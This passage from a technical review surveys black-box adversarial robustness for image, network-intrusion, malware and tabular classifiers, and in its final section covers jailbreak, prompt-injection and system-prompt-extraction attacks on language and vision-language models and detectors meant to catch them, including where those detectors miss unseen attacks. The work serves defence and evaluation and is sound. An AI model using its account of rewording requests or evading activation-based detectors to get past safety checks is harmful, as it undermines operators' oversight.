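The benchmark by Wang and colleagues reported a 60.9% attack success rate against an adversarially trained model, but it allowed a perturbation budget four times larger than RobustBlack's and counted the model's ordinary errors as successes. It also included newer attacks, such as OPS, that RobustBlack did not. The low success rates in RobustBlack therefore apply to small perturbations and to attacks published up to about 2022.

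Models that did better under AutoAttack generally also did better against black-box attacks, although the differences disappeared among the top few. One exception was an ensemble of a robust network and an ordinary one. It ranked second on the leaderboard, but seven of the attacks succeeded against it more often than against models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest this is because the ordinary member shares weaknesses with the ordinary surrogates. Adding such a member to raise clean accuracy can therefore make an ensemble more vulnerable to transfer attacks.

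As in earlier studies, robust surrogates worked better against robust targets. Switching to them raised attack success by 6.4 points on average. BASES's success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, but this was close to a best case for the attacker because one of the new surrogates was a smaller Swin model from the same group as the target. Against an undefended network, the same switch lowered success by 35 points on average, so an attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained would have to try both kinds of surrogate.

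Given these results, a defence that claims only black-box robustness should be compared with an adversarially trained model rather than an undefended network. Plain adversarial training easily beats an undefended network and also gives some protection if the weights leak. Against an adversarially trained model, the strongest argument for a black-box defence may be its clean accuracy. PubDef's lead of about 16 points over its baseline on clean ImageNet images benefits an operator who rarely faces attacks, but PubDef offers no protection once an attacker has the weights.

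### When transfer and query attacks call for different settings

A black-box defence has to resist at least two kinds of attacker, those using transfer attacks and those using query attacks, and a change that stops one may help the other. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) found that even ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, can have this effect. They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The transfer attack used ten surrogate models at once, and the query attack was Square with 500 queries. The table gives accuracy in percent.

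| Model | Learning rate | Clean | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| One network | 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| Seven networks, all trained on the full data | 0.0001 | 87 | 52 | 28 |
| Seven networks, all trained on the full data | 0.1 | 96 | 0 | 40 |
| Seven networks, each trained on its own share | 0.0001 | 65 | 61 | 20 |
| Seven networks, each trained on its own share | 0.1 | 86 | 63 | 41 |

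For one network, lowering the learning rate from the usual 0.1 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 0% to 48%, but halved it under the query attack. On ImageNet, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20%, but reduced it under the query attack from 34% to 12%. Clean accuracy also fell by 22 points, so poorer training may explain much of the loss under the query attack.

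Zimmer and Karame attribute the conflict to smoothness. A high learning rate tends to produce a smoother model, which a query attacker can fool only with a larger perturbation. But surrogates are usually smooth too, and their gradients align better with those of a smooth target. The experiments support this second claim better than the theory does. The theory uses a bound much like the one in *TRS*, which rises as the target becomes less smooth. The argument therefore works only if the gradients become dissimilar enough to outweigh that increase.

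The surrogates all used default training settings, so a target trained with a low learning rate may resist attacks crafted on them mainly because it differs from them. An attacker could train surrogates with a low learning rate too.

The last row of the table shows the least conflict between robustness to transfer attacks and robustness to query attacks. Giving each ensemble member its own share of the training data raised transfer accuracy from 0% to 63% at the usual learning rate without reducing accuracy under query attacks, though clean accuracy fell by ten points. This is a simple way to make members fail on different inputs, and it had a larger effect than changing the learning rate.

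In a search over 100 combinations of settings, the best compromise for a single network was 87% clean accuracy, 51% under transfer attacks and 30% under query attacks. Adversarial training still did better under both attacks, with about 86%, 69% and 68% on the same three measures, although it could take up to 40 GPU hours per model.

### How evaluation is done now

AutoAttack reports accuracy at one budget and gives no indication of how much a better attack might find. Scionis and colleagues proposed an alternative in July 2026. Their attacks look for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. If $d(x)$ is the smallest size found for image $x$ in a test set $\mathcal{D}$, robust accuracy at every budget follows from a single run:

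$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\mathbb{1}[\,d(x)>\varepsilon\,]$$

Suppose the sizes for five images are 2, 5, 9, 12 and 20 pixel levels. Robust accuracy is then 60% at a budget of 8 and 40% at a budget of 10.

No single attack finds the smallest perturbation on every image, so the method runs a large pool of attacks and keeps the best result for each image. The resulting curve is called the attack frontier. Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so a greedy procedure picks a smaller ensemble. At each step, it gives more computation to whichever attack brings the ensemble's curve closest to the frontier per unit of computation added. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 of the 1,000 steps available, because running them longer rarely helps. Computation is counted in queries, but these include passes that compute gradients, so the tests are white-box.

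The researchers compared their ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 defences they had not used to build the ensembles. For L2 perturbations, an ensemble with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. For L1, the count rose from 8 defences at 4,000 queries to all 13 at 12,000. For L∞, it reached 10.

They also rank defences without choosing a single budget. They find the highest accuracy among the tested models at each budget, then score each model by how far its whole accuracy curve falls below these maxima. On ImageNet under AutoAttack, all ten models moved at least two places when the L∞ budget changed.

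The frontier is limited by the attacks in the pool. If they all follow the gradient and the model masks its gradients, the smaller ensemble may closely match the frontier while both miss most of the adversarial examples. Evaluating a defence with unusual components still requires an attack designed for it.

### Tests for a claim of black-box robustness

A developer who claims that a defence resists black-box attackers should be able to show that it passes these tests:

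1. **Baseline:** It beats an adversarially trained model of the same architecture on the same attacks, and the developer reports clean accuracy for both.
2. **Surrogates:** It resists recent transfer attacks built on ordinary and robust surrogates, including transformers and copies trained on the defence's own answers.
3. **Queries:** It resists score-based and label-only attacks with a stated number of queries. If the defence is random, the attacker may repeat each query and average the results.
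4. **Full access:** The developer reports accuracy under an adaptive white-box attack on the whole defence, even if the weights will stay secret. No black-box attack does more damage than this one.
5. **Budgets:** The results cover a range of budgets, and someone has checked the size of each finished perturbation against the original image.
6. **Counting:** An image counts as correct only if it survives every attack, and the test set is large enough for the claimed gain to exceed the margin of error.

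## Evidence from network intrusion detection and tabular data

Most research on these defences uses images, where an attacker can change any pixel slightly. An intrusion detector instead reads fields from a network connection record, such as duration and packet counts. A fraud detector reads transactions, and a malware detector reads program files. Attackers have strong motives to evade all three, but they can't change these inputs as freely as pixels.

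### What the attacker can change

In network traffic and tabular data, features depend on one another. An attacker who sends more packets in the same time also raises the packets per second, so no real connection of the same duration has the new count and the old rate. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a malicious PDF. Adding an object makes the file larger, so it may be impossible to add one and also lower the recorded file size.

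The attacker also controls only some of the features. Someone who opens a connection can choose how many packets to send, but not how the other machine replies.

A pixel-style budget means little under these conditions. Suppose a developer scales every field to run from 0 to 1 and allows changes of up to 8/255. A file-size field with a maximum of one gigabyte could then change by 31 megabytes, while a field that records whether a connection uses a certain protocol couldn't change at all, because its value must be 0 or 1. A small change also doesn't guarantee a working attack. Tong and colleagues note that malware authors can insert many instructions that do nothing, which may change the features a lot without affecting the program's behaviour, while removing one JavaScript tag can break the program.

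Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, replace the fixed budget with a threshold computed from the data. For $C$ categorical features and a set $\mathcal{N}$ of numerical ones, it is

$$T = 2C + \sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}}|\mathrm{median}(X_j)|$$

The 2 is there because switching a category turns one entry off and another on. A successful attack counts fully if the altered row lies within distance $T$ of the original. Beyond that, its weight falls to 0.55 at $1.5T$ and 0.1 at $2T$. Impossible rows, such as one that belongs to two categories of the same feature, can incur an extra penalty. The lower weights and the penalty keep unusable rows from making a model look weak, but they can also make a model look robust only because the tool's five attacks were bad at finding valid rows close to the original.

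Attacks that satisfy the constraints can still greatly reduce accuracy, though the size of the drop varies by dataset. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that such an attack cut one neural network's accuracy from 94.4% to 10.6% on the URL dataset, but only from 77.5% to 60.9% on WIDS. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell from 95.9% to 48.3% on URL.

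### Transferable attacks on intrusion detectors

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, September 2026) compared fifteen intrusion detectors under one set of transfer attacks. It used 6.3 million connection records from NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges several earlier datasets. About 18% of the records were malicious. These fell into twenty categories, but the detectors only had to separate malicious records from normal traffic.

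One detector, a feed-forward neural network, also served as the surrogate. The others were standard models, such as random forests, boosted trees and linear classifiers. Alatawi altered malicious records with eight attacks, including FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the query-based ZOO, and counted an attack as successful if the detector labelled the altered record as normal.

The study compared three defences. Plain ensembles combined the detectors that did best on clean data, using majority vote, averaged probabilities or another model trained on their outputs. Adversarial training added the altered records to the training data as a third class, "adversarial". The last was an ensemble of adversarially trained copies of LGBM, a boosted-tree model.

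The table gives results on a mixture of unaltered and altered records. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class, so normal traffic doesn't dominate. The Robustness Index adds balanced accuracy to the F1 score (which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms), subtracts the attack success rate, and rescales the result to between 0 and 1.

| Detectors | Balanced accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Robustness Index |
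|---|---|---|---|
| Single models, average | 79 | 56 | 0.68 |
| Plain ensembles, average | 87 | 56 | 0.74 |
| Adversarially trained models, average | 82 | 25 | 0.80 |
| Adversarially trained ensemble | 98 | 3 | 0.98 |

The plain ensembles did worse than two of the single models, LGBM at 91% and a multilayer perceptron at 89%. Attacks succeeded against the ensembles as often as against the average single model, even though that average includes some weak classifiers. The nine ensemble members included the surrogate, and the reported detection rates imply that only three of the nine caught more than half of the altered records, so a majority vote would miss many.

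(The paper's abstract gives the average attack success against undefended models as 41%, but the 56% in its body fits the detection rates.)

PGD, FGSM and DeepFool transferred with median success rates of 82% to 88%, even though many of the targets were tree-based. Simple attacks on images often transfer much less well between architectures. The comparison is loose because Alatawi altered the fields directly and did not check that real traffic could produce the altered values.

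The adversarially trained ensemble stopped every attack except ZOO, which succeeded 27% of the time. But it was trained on the same eight attacks, generated with the same surrogate model, so the test doesn't measure robustness to unseen attacks. Combining models added little, since a single adversarially trained LGBM already had a Robustness Index of 0.95.

The ensemble may have learned to recognise traces of these attacks. Another classifier identified with 97% accuracy which of the eight attacks had altered a record, and made almost no errors on PGD, FGSM, DeepFool or ZOO. Learned attack invariance is meant to discard such traces, but training can encourage a detector with an "adversarial" class to use them. The detector could therefore miss a new attack that leaves different traces.

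A more varied set of surrogates would make a harder test. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker who builds each perturbation on several surrogates that differ in number of layers and filter size.

### Features the attacker cannot reach

A developer who knows which features an attacker can change could leave those features out of the detector. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) turns this idea into a guarantee. Its detectors are language models fine-tuned to classify traffic from connection records written as text.

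The guarantee uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, here 95%. The developer scores held-out records by $s(x,y)=1-p(y\mid x)$, where $p(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability for the true label $y$. The threshold $\hat q$ is roughly the 95th percentile of these scores. For a new record, the set $\mathcal{C}(x)$ contains every label whose score is at most $\hat q$.

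This works only if new records resemble the held-out ones. On the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset, random changes to the attacker's features cut coverage, the share of sets that contain the correct label, to 39%. Li restored it to about 95% by computing the threshold from records perturbed in the same way, but the sets then contained an average of 4.2 of the five possible labels. With this threshold, coverage stayed near 95% under transfer attacks. It fell to about 87% for one language model and 76% to 79% for another when the attacker could query the target, try 20 changes and keep the most damaging one.

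Li's alternative starts from the attack orbit of a record, which contains every version of it that the attacker can produce:

$$O(x)=\{x\}\cup\{P(x+\delta):\delta\in\Delta\}$$

The allowed changes Δ affect only the features under the attacker's direct control, and $P$ then recomputes every feature that depends on them. Let $\phi(x)$ be the part of the record that the model reads. If $\phi(x')=\phi(x)$ for every $x'$ in the orbit, the guarantee follows in four steps:

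1. The model reads only $\phi(x)$, so every label gets the same score for $x'$ as for $x$.
2. The threshold comes from held-out records, so attacking the new record doesn't change it.
3. The same scores and threshold produce the same set of labels, $\mathcal{C}(x')=\mathcal{C}(x)$.
4. The set for the clean record contains the correct label with at least 95% probability, so the set for the attacked record does too.

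This holds even if the attacker knows the weights, the threshold and the true label. It doesn't make the model more accurate, and if the model misclassifies a clean record, it also misclassifies the attacked version.

Li had no complete list of the dependencies between features, so the method finds them by experiment. It changes the controllable features at random, recomputes the rest and drops any other feature that changes as a result. On RT-IoT2022, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, this left five of the twenty fields that the models normally use. The table gives percentage accuracy under the 20-try query attack, with ranges covering three language models. Li tested the middle version on only one of these models.

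| Fields the model reads | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty | 99.4–99.6 | 5–12 |
| All except directly controlled ones | 94.2 | 93.2 |
| Neither controlled nor dependent ones | 85.7–92.2 | 85.7–92.2 |

Exact invariance lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 14 points. None of the 180 attack attempts changed the models' input text. This suggests that the search had found every dependent field this attack could change, but a limited number of random trials can't rule out others.

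Removing only the directly controlled fields left a gap in coverage of 0.5 to 1.0 points, but it still gave higher accuracy under attack than exact invariance did. In this test, guaranteeing invariance therefore reduced accuracy more than the attack it prevented would have. A stronger attack might do more damage through the dependent fields that remain.

The main weakness is the list of features the attacker supposedly can't change. The five remaining fields include the connection's duration and the number of packets the other machine sends back. An attacker could probably lengthen a connection by pausing, and could affect the replies by changing its requests. The proof would still be valid, but it would no longer apply to that attacker.

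Invariance learned from sample attacks can fail when a new algorithm or surrogate produces different perturbations. Li's method doesn't depend on the attack algorithm or surrogate, but it requires the developer to know what the attacker controls. It also has no direct equivalent for ordinary image attacks, because an attacker who can change every pixel can change every input feature.

### Features that malware needs

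A feature may also stay the same because changing it would defeat the attacker's purpose. Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing only that feature would break the malware. One example is the path within a malicious PDF's structure that leads to the script the file runs.

Researchers found eight conserved features among the 6,087 used by SL2013, a PDF malware detector. When ordinary statistical selection was set to keep eight features, only three of those it kept were conserved. A feature may predict malware well only because it reflects a habit of malware authors, such as leaving the author field blank, which they can easily change.

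Their main attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a PDF, then runs the file in a sandbox to check that it still behaves maliciously. They compared detectors retrained on EvadeML with detectors retrained on a simpler attack that changes feature values directly. The table gives the percentage of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML failed to evade each detector.

| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
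|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 2 |
| Simple attack on any feature | 62 | 70 |
| Simple attack, conserved features held fixed | 87 | 100 |
| EvadeML | 96 | 98 |

Holding the conserved features fixed made the simple attack a much better substitute for the real one and gave broader protection. Under MalGAN, which only adds features, detectors trained this way caught all of the files, while most of those hardened against EvadeML caught none.

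Using only the conserved features was less successful. This version of SL2013 resisted EvadeML on every file, but at a setting that wrongly flagged 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of ordinary malicious ones. The equivalent version of another detector, PDFRate, failed completely when the researchers wrote the names of key tags in hexadecimal. The files still contained the features, but the program that extracts them no longer recognised them. A version of PDFRate that used all its features and was trained with the conserved ones held fixed still caught 98% of the files. Li's guarantee would also fail if an attacker could exploit a bug like this.

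### Ensembles built from subsets of features

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, June 2026) introduces RESSAP, an ensemble whose members each use a different subset of the features. RESSAP uses an existing classifier to score each feature for importance and robustness. Importance is how much accuracy drops when the feature's values are shuffled between rows, and robustness is higher when small random noise in the feature affects accuracy less. Half the subsets contain the features with the highest sum of the two scores, a quarter contain the most important features, and a quarter contain the most robust. Each member trains on noisy copies of its data, and a random third of the members classify each input.

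The only test used 600 synthetic rows with ten features each. A row's label depended on whether the length of its feature vector was above the median. The attack queried the model to find the boundary between the classes.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.2 | 100 |
| RESSAP | 96.5 | 32.5 |
| Without feature selection | 91.7 | 51.5 |
| Without random choice of members | 96.5 | 35.6 |
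| Without added noise | 97.2 | 36.8 |

Feature selection made the largest difference, and choosing members at random lowered attack success by only three points. For 78% of the rows, attackers also needed more queries to evade RESSAP than to evade the original classifier.

These results provide little evidence about real detectors. The attack was designed for classifiers with a convex decision region, which an ensemble may not have, and an attacker who expected random answers could repeat queries and average them. The subsets also overlap heavily. Those based on the same ranking all include its top feature, so about half the members use the same feature. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that they used only synthetic data and did not compare RESSAP with other robust methods.

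Choosing subsets at random can provide a guarantee that RESSAP lacks. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) notes that such ensembles can be certifiably robust when the attacker may change only a limited number of features. If each member uses a random five of 100 features, changing two features affects only 9.8% of the possible subsets. Each affected member can switch its vote from the winning label to another, so the result can't change if the winner leads by more than 19.6 percentage points. A limit on the number of changed fields suits tabular data better than a pixel budget does, but the guarantee weakens if changing one field also changes several dependent ones.

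### Which image findings carry over

There is also clear evidence in malware detection that training on one attack may not protect against another. Tong and colleagues show this for PDFs, and *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* shows it for Windows programs. The second paper also tests AdvDA, a detector that, like DIAL, uses a discriminator to make features look alike across two domains, in this case older and newer malware. White-box PGD evaded AdvDA every time, while MalGuise, which rewrites a program without changing what it does, succeeded 13% of the time. Features that stay the same as malware evolves are therefore not necessarily robust to attack.

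The drop in detection that comes with robustness also depends on how the developer builds the training set. Training AdvDA on MalGuise-altered versions of the newer malware cut the attack's success rate to 5% and lowered detection of unaltered malware by at most 4 points. Training on altered versions of the older malware as well cut the success rate to 3% but lowered detection of unaltered malware by 32 to 44 points.

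Adversarial training stops most transfer attacks on malware detectors too, though adding an ensemble has mixed effects. In *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, Li and Li (2020) trained Android malware detectors on several forms of PGD, then attacked the detectors with a mixture that repeatedly applied whichever of five methods did the most damage. The table gives the percentage of malicious apps that each detector still caught.

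| Dataset and attack | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network | Adversarially trained ensemble | Ensemble with diversity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, transferred | 23.1 | 94.2 | 97.3 | 96.9 |
| Drebin, white-box | 0.0 | 63.1 | 36.1 | 51.0 |
| Androzoo, transferred | 3.5 | 85.6 | 93.9 | 97.2 |
| Androzoo, white-box | 0.6 | 19.1 | 36.5 | 30.1 |

Both ensembles beat the single adversarially trained network under the transferred mixture and most of the other transfer attacks, but on Androzoo the single network did slightly better against an attack that makes malware resemble harmless apps. The ensembles did much worse than the single network under the white-box mixture on Drebin, but better on Androzoo. Li and Li conclude that ensembles help when their members are robust enough. This also fits the results for Alatawi's plain ensembles, since most of their members were easy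 to fool.

The results on diversity fit the image research less well. On Drebin, the average correlation between members' outputs under the white-box attack was 0.18 in the ordinary ensemble and 0.39 in the one trained for diversity, yet the one trained for diversity caught more malware. The members' individual strength probably mattered more than their diversity.

High detection rates under transfer attacks call for as much caution here as in image research. *Phantomware* (2026) reports that its detector caught 1,886 of 1,961 adversarial malware samples (96%), but the attacks were optimised against other detectors.

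Perturbation budgets carry over worst, because a small change may produce a file that doesn't work. When Li and Li ran eight of their altered apps in an emulator, three worked, two installed but failed to run, and three failed to install. Some of the evasions they counted would therefore have been useless to an attacker, so the detectors may be safer in practice than the table suggests.

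## Evidence from language and vision-language models

An attacker can rewrite a language model's entire input. They can translate a request for dangerous information, put it in a story or split it into innocent-looking parts without changing what is being requested, so a limit on the size of the change is of little use. Trying to get past a model's refusals in this way is called jailbreaking. In a prompt injection, the attacker instead hides instructions in text, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for someone else.

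Most of the relevant research concerns detectors, which read a prompt or the model's activations and flag suspected attacks. For a detector of harmful requests, an attack-invariant feature would indicate harm however the attacker words the request. Few studies train for such features or combine several models, so most of the evidence is indirect and comes from testing detectors on attacks outside their training data.

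### Attacked images in vision-language models

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so attackers can still use small pixel changes against it. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduces SAEgis, a detector for images altered this way. It adds a sparse autoencoder to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct each activation vector from at most 64 of its 32,768 features.

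The developer then runs clean and attacked images through the model and selects the 256 features that respond more strongly and more widely to the attacked ones. The model divides an image into a set $T$ of small pieces, or tokens. If $a_{i,t}(x)$ is the activation of selected feature $i$ at token $t$ of image $x$, SAEgis computes the average number of selected features active per token:

$$N(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{i=1}^{256}\mathbb{1}[\,a_{i,t}(x)>0\,]$$

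SAEgis flags an image $x$ if $N(x)$ exceeds a threshold that only 2% of clean development images exceed. The selected features indicate that an attack took place, whereas Zhou and colleagues wanted features that describe the image and that the attack does not change. SAEgis can detect an unfamiliar attack only if that attack activates many of the same features as the familiar one.

The tests used two sets of everyday images, one set of medical images and three transfer attacks. The table gives average F1 scores. For the last column, the researchers selected features using an older attack, SSA-CWA, and tested them on the newer M-Attack and FOA-Attack. The raw-activation detector compares an image's activations with the averages for clean and attacked images. PIP, an earlier detector, uses the model's attention patterns.

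| Detector | Same dataset and attack | New dataset | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, one layer | 93.0 | 75.1 | 50.8 |
| Raw activations, three layers | 98.0 | 82.2 | 98.0 |
| PIP | 95.0 | 79.4 | 89.3 |
| SAEgis, one layer | 93.7 | 88.4 | 56.0 |
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.3 | 94.4 | 97.2 |

Sparse features helped with new datasets but not with new attacks, where raw activations from three layers did just as well. The choice of layers mattered more for new attacks. The single layer in the table connects the model's vision and language parts. Using the first vision layer instead raised SAEgis's score on new attacks from 56.0 to 94.2.

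The overlap between the selected features helps explain this. In the first vision layer, the three attacks share many of their 256 features. In deeper layers, SSA-CWA shares fewer and fewer with the other two, while M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which have similar designs, still share most of theirs. The researchers suggest that all three attacks leave similar fine textures but shift the model's overall representation of the image in different ways. An attack that avoided such textures might therefore evade the first-layer features too.

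The researchers had used FOA-Attack in preliminary tests to choose the layers, so it was not entirely unseen. False alarms rose on unfamiliar images. When SAEgis took its features and threshold from medical images, the three-layer version caught every M-Attack image in one set of everyday images, but its precision of 84% implies that it flagged about 19 of the 100 clean images. The equivalent raw-activation detector flagged about 77. None of the tests used an attacker who knew about SAEgis.

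*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a detector trained without attack-specific data. On three models, the detector's AUROC averaged 0.97 to 0.98 across five attacks. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input.

### Combining layers to detect hidden instructions

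Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, combine decisions from several layers of one language model to detect prompt injections. Their method, AEGIS, is unrelated to SAEgis. It assumes that models trained to follow instructions represent instructions differently from ordinary information. In each layer, it looks for this difference along the direction

$$w\propto\Sigma_I^{-1}(\mu_I-\mu_K)$$

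where $\mu_I$ and $\mu_K$ are the average activations for instructions and for information, and $\Sigma_I$ is the covariance of the instruction activations. Multiplying by the inverse covariance reduces the weight of directions in which instructions differ among themselves, for example because of their wording.

The score of layer $l$ is $S_l=w_l\cdot h_l$, where $h_l$ is the layer's activation. With hard voting, each layer whose score reaches a threshold $b_l$ counts as one vote for "attack", and AEGIS flags the text if there are at least Γ votes. With soft voting, AEGIS puts the scores on a common scale and adds them, so one layer with an extreme score can outweigh the others.

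Chen and colleagues derive a robustness radius for hard voting. Since $w_l$ has length 1, the smallest change in the activation that would make layer $l$ switch its vote from "safe" to "attack" is

$$R_l=b_l-S_l$$

AEGIS flags a text only if at least Γ layers vote "attack", so a change smaller than the Γ-th smallest radius $R_l$ cannot turn a safe decision into an alarm. For example, if three layers have radii of 1, 4 and 6 and AEGIS needs two votes, a change of size 3 could switch only one layer's vote, so the text would remain unflagged.

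This guarantee covers false alarms on safe text, not attempts to hide an injection. A similar calculation could show how far an attacker must move the activations to escape detection, but Chen and colleagues don't report one. Their main experiments also use soft voting, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

A guarantee about activations is also weaker than one about inputs, because the attacker controls the activations only through the choice of words. Changing one word could move an activation by more than the radius, and the paper doesn't bound how far it can move. The radius therefore doesn't tell an operator how many words an attacker can safely be allowed to change. In randomized smoothing of an image classifier, the radius is a distance in pixel values, which the attacker changes directly. To get an equivalent result for text, Chen and colleagues would have to define a set of allowed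 edits and prove a limit on how far each can move the activations. Such a set is very hard to define when the attacker can rewrite the text freely.

In the main tests on Qwen3-4B, AEGIS missed almost no attacks, whether or not it had trained on them:

| Attacks | Missed (%) |
|---|---|
| Two seen in training | 0.10–0.16 |
| Six unseen | 0.00–0.21 |

The detector wrongly flagged 2.9% of safe texts. (The paper's text gives 0.29%, but 2.9% fits its accuracy figures.) InjecGuard, an earlier detector, wrongly flagged 2.4% of safe texts but missed 77% of the simplest injections.

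The unseen attacks were much like the seen ones, because all eight insert an instruction, which is what AEGIS checks for. An inserted instruction resembles the conserved features that Tong and colleagues found in malware, because an injection usually achieves nothing without one. But harmless texts such as recipes, manuals and work emails also contain instructions. The safe test texts came from seven standard language tasks, such as grammar correction and spam detection, so the results may underestimate false alarms in ordinary use.

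The benefit of combining layers varied between models. On Llama-3.1-8B, three layers starting at the middle of the network missed 22.3% of the injections that combine several tricks, while seven layers missed 3.9%. However, three layers starting slightly deeper missed 3.1%, so choosing better layers worked as well as adding more.

Chen and colleagues also argue that false alarms become exponentially rarer with more layers if the layers make independent mistakes. They acknowledge that independence may not hold, and layers of one network are especially likely to share errors because each builds on the one before.

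### Do different jailbreaks share features?

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether each attempt would succeed. On attack methods seen in training, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the five models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. When the researchers left a method out of training, mean accuracy on it was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features.

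In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) measured the average change in a model's activations when each type of jailbreak was added to a harmful request. On four models that are easy to jailbreak, the changes caused by different types had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. Subtracting one type's change from the activations also stopped many jailbreaks of other types.

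These findings are compatible because the two studies made different comparisons. Ball and colleagues compared jailbreaks with plain requests, while Kirch and colleagues' probes had to separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones. If nearly every jailbreak causes the same shift, Ball and colleagues would detect it, but it wouldn't help a probe predict which jailbreaks succeed.

A detector also needs to recognise harm after the attack has changed the activations. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that some activations related to harm persist even when a jailbreak succeeds. A training-free detector that reads these activations performed competitively with existing detectors. This is the closest evidence for attack-invariant features in language models, but an attacker who knew which activations the detector used could try to suppress them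 too.

Some apparent invariance arises because the attacks leave the request intact. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) reports nearly identical scores for six families of jailbreak templates, including role-play and fill-in-the-blank prompts. It attributes this to harmful words that remain in every template, but an attacker who rewrites the request can replace those words. *TERM* (2026) plots activations from Llama-3.1-8B and finds that jailbreak families occupy several regions and that some families overlap with harmless prompts.

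### Prompt classifiers on unseen attacks

Detectors do well on unseen attacks that resemble those they were trained on. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left each of four attack families out of training in turn and still detected 99.98% of the attacks, with no false alarms. All four families try to extract a model's hidden instructions, which probably makes them easier to recognise as a group. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) found near-perfect detection of three held-out types that closely resembled types in the training data, but worse detection of more distinctive types.

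Testing on familiar datasets can also overstate a detector's performance. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gathered 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations. The probe's AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts and 0.912 when each test dataset was new. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Leaving out a category of attack instead of one dataset lowered accuracy on plain harmful requests from 71.1% to 44.6%, but hardly affected accuracy on jailbreaks or hidden injections.

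Fomin also examined the 50 sparse-autoencoder features with the most influence on the classifier. On Llama, 28% of these features lost at least half their weight when the training data omitted one particular dataset, and on Gemma-3-27B, 44% did. These features probably helped the classifier recognise a dataset's style. Sparse features therefore do not necessarily generalise, even though they helped SAEgis on new image datasets.

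One of Fomin's experiments comes close to testing learned invariance on text. It used domain-adversarial training, the approach behind DIAL, with a discriminator trained to identify each prompt's dataset. This raised accuracy on held-out datasets by only 0.4 points, and Fomin found no settings that gave a stable improvement. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one injection dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. Some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps identify attacks, so removing it can lower accuracy. However, Fomin was looking for features that stay the same across datasets rather than across attacks, and one dataset may contain many kinds of attack.

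### Detection with few false alarms

A detector that reads every prompt must rarely flag harmless ones. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on twelve jailbreak families, setting each threshold on real users' prompts. The table gives detection rates for Llama-2 in percent. SAA is a jailbreak that adds an unnatural-looking suffix to the prompt. The perplexity detector flags improbable text, while the others use the model's activations or gradients.

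| Detector | Average AUROC | Average detection, 1% false alarms | Average detection, 5% false alarms | SAA detection, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.935 | 12.5 | 57.0 | 0 |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 22.0 | 69.7 | 0 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 7.9 | 48.8 | 0 |
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 36.3 | 70.5 | 0 |
| Perplexity | 0.574 | 17.1 | 25.2 | 100 |

The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.950 but detected only 36.3% of attacks on average at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It was trained on harmful requests but not on any of the twelve jailbreak families used in the test.

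Including examples of one attack in a detector's reference data could weaken protection against others. The detector MTK compares each prompt with a bank of harmless and harmful examples. On Llama-3, replacing 200 of the 800 harmful examples with SAA-style prompts raised SAA detection from 0.2% to 100%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Training an image classifier on one attack can likewise make it less robust to others.

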